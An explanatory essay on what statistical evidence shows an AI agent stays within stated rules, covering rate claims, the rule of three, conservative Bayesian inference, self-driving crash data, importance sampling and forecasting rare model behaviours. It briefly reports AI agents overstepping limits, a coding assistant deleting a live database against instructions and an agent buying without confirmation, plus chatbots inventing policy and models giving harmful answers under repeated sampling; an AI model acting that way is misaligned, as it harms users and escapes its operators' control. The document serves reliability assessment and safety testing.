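# What counts as adequate evidence that a probabilistic system stays within bounds

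## What it means to say that a system stays within bounds

A probabilistic system is one that can behave differently on two occasions even if nobody has changed it. People who certify aircraft, license nuclear reactors and approve drugs have long had to decide how much evidence about such a system is enough. The same question now applies to AI agents. An agent is a program in which a large language model, trained on text to continue it, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools such as a payment service or a customer database. People who give an agent these tools normally give it rules too, and want to know that it follows them. Tests help, but a probabilistic system can pass every test and still break a rule later.

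Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe two such cases in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Both agents had looked capable in internal assessments.

### Where the chance comes from

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so in theory the same request should always get the same answer.

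In practice, a model at temperature zero does not always give the same answer to the same request. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model received one request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers varied because the server handles requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on traffic, affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes the token chosen. When the researchers fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 answers agreed, but the model ran more slowly.

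So an operator can remove this source of chance, but the inputs still vary. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes an old dispute among software engineers, some of whom held that programs fail systematically and that it made no sense to speak of their reliability as a probability. A program that fails on some input will fail every time that exact input recurs. But nobody knows beforehand which inputs those are or when one will arrive, and the probability expresses this ignorance. Even tiny differences between inputs can cause trouble for language models. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models coped well with broken tools but did worse when someone reworded the instructions.

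The surroundings change too. An agent chooses which tool to call, but the result is partly random. In an example from *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025), a suite of software tests may pass, fail or time out. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) notes that companies that host models also update them without notice and replace the code that runs them. As a result, a test "may pass in one run and fail in another" with no change to the system, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026). Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times on 15 models, at temperature zero wherever the model allowed it, and found that agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs.

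### An invented agent and three rules

A trace is the ordered record of the messages, tool calls and tool results in one run of a system. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. A boundary is a stated rule that divides permitted behaviour from forbidden behaviour, and a violation is one occurrence of forbidden behaviour. Nobody can count violations of an instruction such as "Treat customers well" until someone has written down what it forbids.

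The refund agent is an invented example. It works for an online shop, where it answers customers, looks up orders and pays money back. Each month it holds 200,000 conversations and makes 1,000,000 tool calls. It has three boundaries:

- A: no refund above $500 without a recorded approval.
- B: no personal data sent to anyone not entitled to it.
- C: no misleading statement to a customer.

The shop can check A from its records. A short program compares the list of payments with the list of approvals and flags every large refund without an approval. The shop must first decide a few things, such as whether two refunds of $300 on one order count as a refund of $600, and whether an approval that arrives ten minutes late counts. After that, the check requires no judgement. A sample test for a refund task in Anthropic's guide includes this kind of check, a line of code that requires the amount to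 be no more than $100.

B is harder to check. A program can search outgoing messages for card numbers and home addresses and list who received them, but it often cannot determine who was entitled to them. The person typing may be the account holder, a former husband who still has the password, or a daughter who legally manages her father's affairs, and the trace may look the same in all three cases. A message can also disclose personal data in a paraphrase that no search pattern matches.

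Violations of C can only be identified by judgement, because whether a statement misleads depends on what a customer would reasonably take it to mean, and a true sentence can mislead by what it leaves out. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that chatbots fill gaps with invented answers that sound like company policy, and that courts hold the companies responsible for them. Careful judges will not always agree on a case. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who rated a model's replies in conversations about mental health as desirable or undesirable agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time. Customer service replies may be easier to judge, but a count of violations of C will still depend partly on who does the counting.

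### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who says that the refund agent "stays within" boundary A could mean any of these:

1. No possible run of the agent contains a forbidden refund.
2. Forbidden refunds are rarer than a stated rate.
3. If the agent tries to make one, something will catch it and stop it in time.
4. Nobody has found one so far.

The first is a never claim, which a single possible run refutes, however unlikely that run is. Such a claim is almost impossible to support for a language model alone. The model gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the operator excludes unlikely tokens from sampling, almost any text is a possible output, including the text of a forbidden tool call. A never claim about an agent therefore has to depend on something outside the model, such as a payment service that refuses the call.

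The second is a rate claim. Mature safety fields mostly work with rate claims, even where their language sounds absolute. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains this as a failure that nobody expects in the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type, with an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe. The word "guarantee" has shifted toward rate claims too. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) explicitly uses it for limits on a probability when discussing agents, whereas a buyer who reads "guaranteed" in a brochure will probably take it as a never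 claim.

The third claim concerns the agent together with whatever monitors it, so it can hold even if the agent attempts a forbidden refund every day. Whether it holds depends on what counts as "in time". If the shop holds each refund for an hour before paying, a reviewer has an hour to stop it. With boundary B there may be no such interval, because nobody can take back a home address once a stranger has read it. If a gate blocks a forbidden refund before any money moves, the refund has not taken place. The third claim about the agent then supports a never claim about the agent and the gate combined, provided that every refund passes through the gate.

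The fourth describes a search and its result. It is true even of an agent whose violations everyone overlooked or whose records nobody has opened. Koohestani makes the related point that programs that check an agent while it runs can give strong assurance about the run they observed, but prove nothing about paths the agent did not take.

### Probability and confidence

A rate claim contains two numbers that people often confuse. In "fewer than one violation in 1,000 demands, with 99 percent confidence", the rate describes how often the system goes wrong, and the confidence describes how strongly the evidence supports that rate. Bishop and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about what the world will do from uncertainty in our beliefs about the world. More testing reduces only the second. In their example, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough to support the claim above. Further demands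 without a failure would raise the confidence without changing the system.

Statisticians disagree about what 99 percent confidence means. In the classical interpretation, it means that the method sets the limit too low in at most one case in a hundred. Bishop and colleagues take the Bayesian view that it is a degree of belief, which starts from a prior opinion and changes with the evidence. When testing finds no failures, the choice usually matters little. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini expect the two approaches to agree to within a factor of ten unless the assessor starts with very strong beliefs.

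Bishop and colleagues work out how much the remaining doubt could raise the chance of failure. Suppose an assessor believes that the failure rate is below *y*, but gives probability *x* to being wrong. In the worst case, the rate is *y* if the belief is right, and the system fails every time if it is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most *x* + *y* − *xy*. If *y* is 0.001 and *x* is 0.01, this is about 0.011, eleven times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt. The worst case is deliberately harsh, since few systems fail every time, but it shows why nobody should enter "one in 1,000, with 99 percent confidence" in a calculation as plain "one in 1,000".

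The licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain in the early 1990s depended on this difference. The software for shutting down the reactor had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure with enough confidence, although nobody had shown that the software failed more often. After reviewing the whole plant's safety argument, the regulators accepted a figure of one in 1,000 for the software, partly because a simpler backup system could provide more of the protection.

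### The unit of counting

A violation rate is the number of violations per unit, and the choice of unit can make the same agent look excellent or alarming. Suppose the refund agent makes ten forbidden refunds a month, each in a separate conversation and at random times, and that 2,000 of its monthly tool calls are refunds above $500.

| Unit | Share of units with a violation |
|---|---|
| Tool call | 1 in 100,000 |
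| Conversation | 1 in 20,000 |
| Refund above $500 | 1 in 200 |
| Day | about 28 percent |
| Month | practically every one |

Every row is correct, but the third is the most informative for boundary A, because looking up an order cannot break the rule and a million such calls only inflate the total. Boundary C is better measured per conversation, since a false impression can build up over several messages. For boundary B, it may be best to count the people affected, because a count by call would treat one call that sends out 5,000 customer records as a single violation.

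Published figures show the same effect. OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01 percent of messages to ChatGPT, but among 0.07 percent of its users in a given week. These figures describe the users' condition, not the model's mistakes, but counting violations per message and per user could just as easily produce a sevenfold gap. In aviation, Littlewood and Strigini suggest counting per flight when the danger is concentrated at take-off and landing. They also calculate that, at a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

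Success rates fall in the same way as the unit grows. *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks for agents, introduced a measure of the chance that an agent succeeds at a task every time in several attempts. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds three times in four will succeed in three attempts in a row only 42 percent of the time.

### From clean tests to "never"

The usual argument for trusting an agent seldom appears in full. Written out for the refund agent, it runs:

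1. The tests showed no violation.
2. If there had been a violation, someone or something would have noticed it.
3. The tests resembled real use.
4. Real use will stay as it was.
5. Therefore the agent never violates the boundary.

The first premise is the fourth claim from the earlier list, and the conclusion is the first claim. Premises two to four connect them, and any of these can be false even when the test report shows no failures. Bishop and colleagues need two of them for their 4,602 demands: the checker must report a failure if and only if one occurs, and test cases must be drawn with the same frequencies as in operation. The fourth premise is about something the tests don't cover. Littlewood and Strigini insist that a product has a reliability only in a particular environment, and in their experience the same operating system performs very differently from one site to another.

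Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. An agent that makes a forbidden refund once in 100,000 tool calls will get through a test of 1,000 typical calls without a violation about 99 times in 100, so a clean result barely distinguishes it from an agent that never makes one. Only a test of every possible run could distinguish them, and Bishop and colleagues regard such exhaustive testing as very rare even for conventional software. The premises do support the claim that, at some level of confidence, violations are rarer than some figure that depends on the number of tests. The first agent is consistent with that claim, but at a million calls a month it would make about ten forbidden refunds a month.

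## What a run of tests without a violation proves

Suppose the shop runs the refund agent through 3,000 test conversations and finds no violations. That rules out high violation rates but not low ones, and a few lines of algebra give the cutoff.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the true chance of a violation in one trial, so that a trial passes with probability 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds for the next, all *n* of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, most people stop believing in a value of *p* once it would produce the clean run less than 5 percent of the time. The limit is where (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05:

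1. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
2. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*.
3. So *np* is about 3, and *p* is about 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The rule gives a 95 percent upper confidence bound, a limit calculated by a method whose limits fall below the true rate in at most 5 percent of cases. The shop's 3,000 clean trials give a bound of 0.1 percent, and a bound of one in a million needs about 3 million clean trials. At 99 percent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, which is why Bishop and colleagues needed about 4,600 clean demands for a bound of one in 1,000.

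For the refund agent, 0.1 percent of conversations is 200 a month. The shop could get a tighter bound by checking a whole month of real use. If none of the 1,000,000 tool calls broke boundary A, the bound is three per million calls, or an average of three forbidden refunds a month. The monthly figure is the same if the shop counts by conversation (three in 200,000) or by refunds above $500 (three in 2,000). To support a claim of no more than one forbidden refund a year, the shop would need three years without a violation, with the same agent and the same kind of traffic.

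Before launch, though, the unit matters a great deal. Among 3,000 tool calls drawn at random, only about six would be refunds above $500, and six clean trials are compatible with a violation in 39 percent of such refunds. If all 3,000 tests instead call for a large refund, the bound of 0.1 percent applies to the 2,000 real ones each month, which is compatible with two violations. The shop therefore gets a much tighter bound from the same number of tests if it tests only the occasions on which the agent could break the rule, as long as its invented refunds resemble the real ones.

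An agent can easily fail such a test even if its true violation rate is well below the 0.1 percent limit. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 3,000, a third of the limit, would get through 3,000 trials without a violation only 37 percent of the time. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 28,000.

Estimating a low violation rate takes many more trials than showing that the rate is below a given limit. About 300,000 trials without a violation would show that violations are rarer than 1 in 100,000. Estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about ten million trials, according to *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026).

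All this depends on decisions made before the arithmetic. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists ten of them, including the unit, the definition of failure and the way of judging outcomes, and argues that several become difficult at once for language models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that memory and tool use make one task depend on another, so independence is one of the weaker assumptions for agents.

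### When some trials fail

The rule of three applies only when there are no violations. For *k* violations in *n* trials, the usual choice is the exact binomial bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. This bound is the violation rate *p* at which *n* trials would produce *k* or fewer violations 5 percent of the time. At that rate, the sum of C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, with *i* running from 0 to *k*, equals 0.05, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* trials out of *n*. When *k* = 0, the sum has one term, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting it equal to 0.05 gives the rule of three, *p* ≈ 3/*n*, for large *n*.

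| Violations found | Upper bound after 3,000 trials | Trials needed for a bound of 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 percent | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16 percent | 4,700 |
| 2 | 0.21 percent | 6,300 |
| 5 | 0.35 percent | 10,500 |
| 10 | 0.56 percent | 17,000 |

A test run with one violation can still support a rate claim, but it needs about 1,700 more trials than a run with none. This holds only if the testers chose the number of trials beforehand and did not continue until the results looked acceptable.

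The shop will want to repair the agent after a violation, but the table no longer applies then because the repaired agent is a different system. The old trials are evidence about the version before the repair, so strictly the count goes back to zero. Developers who want to keep counting those trials need an argument from outside the tests that the repair made nothing worse.

### The odds that the next run is clean too

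The shop's manager may want to know how likely next month is to be clean, rather than a bound on *p*. Bayesian statistics provides that probability directly, but it needs a prior opinion about *p*. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the tests. A clean run of *n* trials multiplies the weight of each rate by (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance of such a run at that rate. The chance of *m* more clean trials is the average of (1 − *p*)ᵐ under the new weights. This is the integral of (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ divided by the integral of (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

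When *m* equals *n*, the probability is about one half. After one clean month, the refund agent has about an even chance of a second, and about one chance in twelve of completing the year without a violation.

Many people find this result too gloomy, and that is partly due to the prior. A uniform prior sounds neutral, but it gives a probability of only one in 1,000 to all violation rates below 0.1 percent, which is very pessimistic for a carefully built agent. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight near zero. With it, the 95 percent limit after *n* clean trials is about 1.9/*n* instead of 3/*n*, and the probability of repeating a clean run rises from 50 to 71 percent. The clean run can't settle which prior is right. The difference is tolerable here, but under either prior, one clean month is not good evidence that a whole year will be clean.

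### Rates too low to test

In 1993 Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which begins with the same arithmetic. Supporting a bound of one failure in a billion hours, roughly the aviation standard for catastrophic failures, requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take one computer about 342,000 years, or 1,000 computers running in parallel 342 years.

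Butler and Finelli then considered two ways to avoid such long tests. One was to plot how failures become rarer as programmers find and remove faults, and to extrapolate the trend. But the remaining faults are the ones that take longest to appear, so following the trend down to such low rates also takes an enormous amount of testing. The other was redundancy. If two separately written programs each fail once in 30,000 hours, and fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But experiments had shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Showing that joint failures are that rare would require testing the pair for about as long as a single program held to the same failure rate.

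Littlewood and Strigini, in their paper of the same year, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. Someone with no strong opinion beforehand who sees a system run for a given time without failure should give it about even odds of surviving the same time again. A billion hours without failure therefore give about an even chance of another billion. They also found that a good development process, experience with earlier products, and mathematical proof can all raise confidence. But nobody has observed how often a well-run process yields a failure rate of one in a billion, so inferring that rate from the process remains a guess. An assessor who is almost certain before the test can be almost certain after it, but that certainty comes from the assessor's prior belief rather than the test.

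How far this applies to an agent depends on the cost of a trial. At ten cents each, 3 million simulated conversations would cost $300,000, which a large company might well pay to establish a bound of one in a million. Checking the results for boundary A takes almost no work. For boundary C, somebody has to read all 3 million conversations, so in practice the bound that testing can establish for C is far higher than one in a million. A developer whose model serves many businesses is closer to the position of the aircraft makers, because the model may handle billions of requests, and a rate of one in a million would then mean thousands of violations.

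### Starting from a partial belief

If a strong prior belief can affect the conclusion this much, it matters where the belief comes from and how much of it an assessor needs. Conservative Bayesian inference tries to address both questions rigorously. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed a version for self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They argue that the standard method makes assessors state a complete prior, a probability for every possible failure rate, when they really know much less. With few or no failures in the data, the details assessors invent to complete the prior can largely determine the result.

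The assessor states only a confidence *θ* that the true rate is no higher than some engineering goal *ε*, and a floor below which no real system's rate could fall. Infinitely many priors fit these two statements. The method finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion about the claimed bound *p* and reports that conclusion. After a run without violations, the worst prior puts probability *θ* exactly at *ε* and the remaining probability just above *p*, because a system that exceeds the bound is most likely to pass the tests if it exceeds it only slightly.

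The required amount of testing then follows from the odds. If *θ* is 90 percent, the odds start at 9 to 1, and the clean run must multiply them by about 2.1 to reach 95 percent confidence, or 19 to 1. If *θ* is 10 percent, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the run must multiply them by 171. A run of *n* clean trials multiplies the odds by about *e* to the power (*p* − *ε*)*n*, so the two cases need *n* = 0.75/(*p* − *ε*) and *n* = 5.1/(*p* − *ε*), compared with 3/*p* under the rule of three.

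The claim for the refund agent might be at most one violation in a million calls, and the goal at most one in 100 million. An assessor who is already 90 percent confident that the agent meets the goal needs about 755,000 clean calls to support the claim, instead of 3 million. An assessor who is only 10 percent confident needs 5.2 million.

The reduction in testing comes entirely from *θ*. With a *θ* of 95 percent, the assessor would need no tests. To justify the belief behind *θ*, Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems that passed similar verification later proved, after long operation, to be free of dangerous faults, and then allowing for doubts about those records. Simulated operation without violations may strengthen the belief. For cars, they place most weight on simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the vehicle, because engineers can verify these by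 conventional methods even when they cannot verify the machine learning at the core.

For boundary A, the shop could have a similar component, a short piece of code in its payment service that refuses large refunds without approval. Engineers can inspect that code, and the industry has decades of experience with such checks. Boundary C has no comparable component. A belief that the agent almost never misleads customers would have to rest on the language model itself, and it is hard to see what track record would justify 90 percent confidence in a rate of one in 100 million.

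Two other features make the method harder to abuse. It never supports a bound lower than the goal, however many clean trials there are, because the stated belief is compatible with a system that only just meets the goal. It can also require much more evidence than classical statistics once failures occur. In an example with 43 fatal accidents, classical statistics needs about 5 billion miles to support a fatality rate 20 percent below that of human drivers, whereas the conservative method with *θ* at 90 percent needs 79 billion. It needs more because the assessor's belief concerned a far lower rate, and the method assumes nothing about the range between that rate and the claim.

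Zhao and colleagues also calculate how much more testing an updated system needs. Suppose version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, just enough to support the claim that its fatality rate is no worse than human drivers'. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse than A, B needs no further miles. At 99 percent certainty it needs 19 million, and at 80 percent it needs 170 million, more than A needed. This may be the paper's most troubling result for developers of agents, who replace the underlying model every few months.

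### Self-driving cars as a test case

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers had caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, matching that rate takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. RAND estimated that showing a rate 20 percent better than the human one, with some deaths along the way, would take about 5 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues calculated that 69 million miles without a death would be enough, instead of 275 million, given 90 percent prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. With 10 percent prior confidence, the requirement rose to 476 million miles.

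These distances seemed out of reach at the time. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) reports that Google had presented 1.4 million miles of road testing to the US Congress. By June 2026 Waymo, the successor to Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, close to RAND's first figure.

That does not settle the question about deaths. RAND's figure of 275 million miles assumes that there were none, and one death would raise it to about 435 million. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant finding about them.

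The evidence is much stronger for less severe crashes. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and 0.29 crashes in which an airbag opened, against 1.61. Both are reductions of 82 percent. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95 percent below the human benchmark, a difference of 55 crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars had about three where human drivers would have had 58. The exact bound for three events in 271.3 million miles is about 0.029 per million, a seventh of the human rate of 0.21. Because this category includes deaths, the same bound applies to fatal crashes, at about 2.9 per 100 million miles. That is well above the human figure RAND used, so the data are not yet enough to show that the cars kill fewer people, though they give no reason to doubt it.

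Three of Waymo's cities had no crash with a serious injury or a death, which makes them a neat exercise in the rule of three:

| City | Miles driven | Upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The record is perfect in all three cities, so a chart of percentages would show a 100 percent reduction for each. But that record is good evidence of an improvement on human drivers in Los Angeles and marginal evidence in Austin, while in Atlanta human drivers could quite easily have matched it by luck.

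Waymo collected and analysed these figures itself, but outside researchers broadly agree. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles and finds 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers. However, Waymo combines the miles from many software releases because each release alone would have too little data. The resulting rate describes the company's record over several years, and applying it to the current release requires assuming that newer versions are no worse. Zhao and colleagues found that even slight doubt about that assumption greatly increases the amount of testing needed.

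Before the crash data accumulated, many people instead counted how often a human safety driver took over, which happened more often than crashes. Takeovers became rarer from year to year, but Zhao, Robu and colleagues warn against reading this as growing safety. As a car improves, its safety driver may trust it more, pay less attention and fail to take over when necessary. A company that knows it will be judged on takeovers also has a reason to reduce takeovers instead of accidents.

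### Making rare violations common

Importance sampling is a way to get more information from each trial. The tester creates conditions in which violations are likely and counts them. To correct for the altered conditions, the tester weights each violation by its probability in real use divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose that one real conversation in 1,000 concerns a refund on an order that a colleague has already reopened, and that the shop suspects violations occur in these conversations. It runs 10,000 tests and makes half of them about reopened orders. These conversations are 500 times as common in the test as in real use, so each violation in them has a weight of 1/500, or 0.002. If the shop finds five, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.002 / 10,000, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need several million conversations to support the same estimate.

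The weak point is the half of the test made up of ordinary conversations. All 5,000 were clean, but by the rule of three they are consistent with a violation rate of up to 0.06 percent, 600 times the estimate. A single violation among them would have a weight of about 2 and would outweigh all the others combined. The estimate of one in a million is therefore only as good as the shop's reasons for believing that it looked for violations in the right place. For this reason, DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* recommends keeping part of the testing budget for normal conditions. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, applies the technique to simulated cars and drones and derives an upper bound on the failure rate, which holds only if the simulator and the assumed operating conditions are realistic.

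Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling on language models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first showed that one harmless answer to a request is weak evidence that a model will always answer it harmlessly. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with a deceptive email to obtain bank details. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary sampling, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

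To avoid drawing 10,000 answers for every request, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations so that it refused less often. They drew answers from this version and weighted each by how likely the original model was to write it. The estimates mostly agreed with those from brute-force sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000.

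This adds the assumption that the twin misbehaves in the same ways as the original. If the original has a harmful behaviour that the twin almost never shows, the estimate will usually miss it. The researchers' comparison with brute force did not test this for the rarest behaviour, because it left out requests for which 10,000 samples had found nothing. Their method also needs access to the model's internals, which a shop that rents its model does not have. They studied single answers from fairly small models, not agents that use tools. They also found that an estimate for one wording may not hold for another. Rephrasing a question about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender raised one model's estimated chance of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

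Newer methods try to avoid using an unsafe version of the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and regularly shifts sampling toward partial answers that seem to be heading for the rare event. This is more efficient only if the tester can tell from a partial answer where it is heading.

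*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the ability to send prompts and read replies. It works in stages, for example by keeping the worst tenth of a batch of prompts, generating new prompts near those, and again keeping the worst tenth. After three rounds, it has reached behaviour with a probability of about one in 1,000. With as few as 200 queries, the researchers estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long replies. But the starting prompts are random strings of tokens from a second model's vocabulary, not requests that anyone would send. The researchers say the probabilities are for comparing models and do not estimate rates in use.

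Red teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave, may find a violation much sooner than any of these methods, but it does not measure how common the violation is. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) states that "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability". One violation is enough to disprove a claim that the system never violates a bound, but a claim about how often it does so needs the weights.

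### Extrapolating from near misses

A pass or fail result doesn't show how likely the system was to fail the test. Two versions of the refund agent may both pass 3,000 trials, even though the probability of a forbidden refund never exceeded 1 in a billion for one version and reached 1 in 50 on one trial for the other. Testers can see the difference if they have access to the model's token probabilities or can repeat each test many times.

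Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, turned this into a forecasting method. For each test query, they measure the probability *q* that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour, then convert it into a score, −log(−log *q*), which spreads out the very small probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as floods and record temperatures, suggests that the highest scores should often follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed them. They fit a line through the ten highest scores and extend it. If the test had 1,000 queries, the line gives a forecast for the worst query in 100,000.

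The researchers tested this method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast how bad the worst of 90,000 would be, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all the settings for such requests, forecasts were that close 72 percent of the time and underestimated the danger 34 percent of the time. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores underestimated it 72 percent of the time. In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes little computation but misses other wordings of the same instructions. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, because they needed to check the forecasts.

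Even when it is accurate only to within a factor of ten, the forecast can be more informative than the rule of three. Under that rule, a thousand trials without a violation are consistent with any rate up to 0.3 percent, whereas the forecast can distinguish an agent that is nowhere near a violation from one that is close.

This extrapolation depends on two assumptions, which Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) state in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. The line must stay straight far beyond the data, and the test set must include the kinds of input that cause the worst results in use. They give an example in which one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably include none of these, while ten billion prompts in use would include about a hundred. If these prompts are a separate kind and not more extreme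 versions of the others, the line describes the other prompts but not these.

This also happens with real data. Schwarzer and Niekum took user prompts that had been marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, chosen because the error was large, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

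They doubt that a better forecaster would help, since scores on common inputs may carry little information about rare ones. Instead, they train the model so that its highest scores fall on a line, with a safeguard against making it more dangerous. This reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model had to guard a password, and by a factor of 14 in a small simulated maze with traps. A gentler form of the training reduced the error by a median factor of 3.3 on the toxic prompts.

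## Whether the test conditions match the conditions of use

The rule of three and similar rules assume that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the system stays the same afterwards. These assumptions matter more than the arithmetic. Kaur (2026) shows in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean result on one mix of inputs puts no upper limit on the violation rate for another mix, unless there is reason to connect the two. Every violation could come from a kind of request that is nearly absent from the test but makes up almost all real use.

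### Trials that repeat one another

The shop's testers are unlikely to write 3,000 separate conversations for the refund agent. They might write 120 scenarios and make 25 versions of each by changing the names, amounts and wording. If the agent handles one version correctly, it will probably handle the other 24 correctly too, so those 24 add less information than 24 new scenarios would.

Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the usual correction to Kish's work on surveys in 1965. Suppose *n* trials fall into clusters of size *m*, and *r* is the correlation between results in the same cluster. The trials are then worth about

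*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent trials, a number called the effective sample size. If *r* is 0, every trial counts in full. If *r* is 1, each cluster counts as a single trial. In one of Kaur's examples, *m* is 25 and *r* is 0.1, which leaves 29 percent of the original number. The shop's 3,000 trials would be worth about 880, and its upper bound would rise from 0.1 to 0.34 percent, or from 200 conversations a month to 680. Kaur warns that using the effective sample size in such a bound is only an approximation. But the direction of the correction is certain, because correlation within clusters makes a clean run more likely at any given violation rate.

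Adding more versions of the same scenarios soon stops helping. With *r* at 0.1, the 120 scenarios can never provide more information than 1,200 independent trials, however many versions the testers make. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about how to divide 400 runs. If results vary much more between tasks than between repetitions of one task, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68 percent lower than running ten tasks 40 times each.

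The shop can't estimate *r* from a clean run, because every trial has the same result. It has to borrow a value, and published values for language models are often well above 0.1. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines when language models name individual people, found a correlation of 0.258 among answers to the same prompt. With about 20 answers per prompt, its 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents up to 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tool use, and found correlations between 0.304 and 0.774. With these values, the shop's 3,000 trials would be equivalent to only about 150 to 360 independent ones. These correlations are a rough guide at best, because they describe correct answers and not violations.

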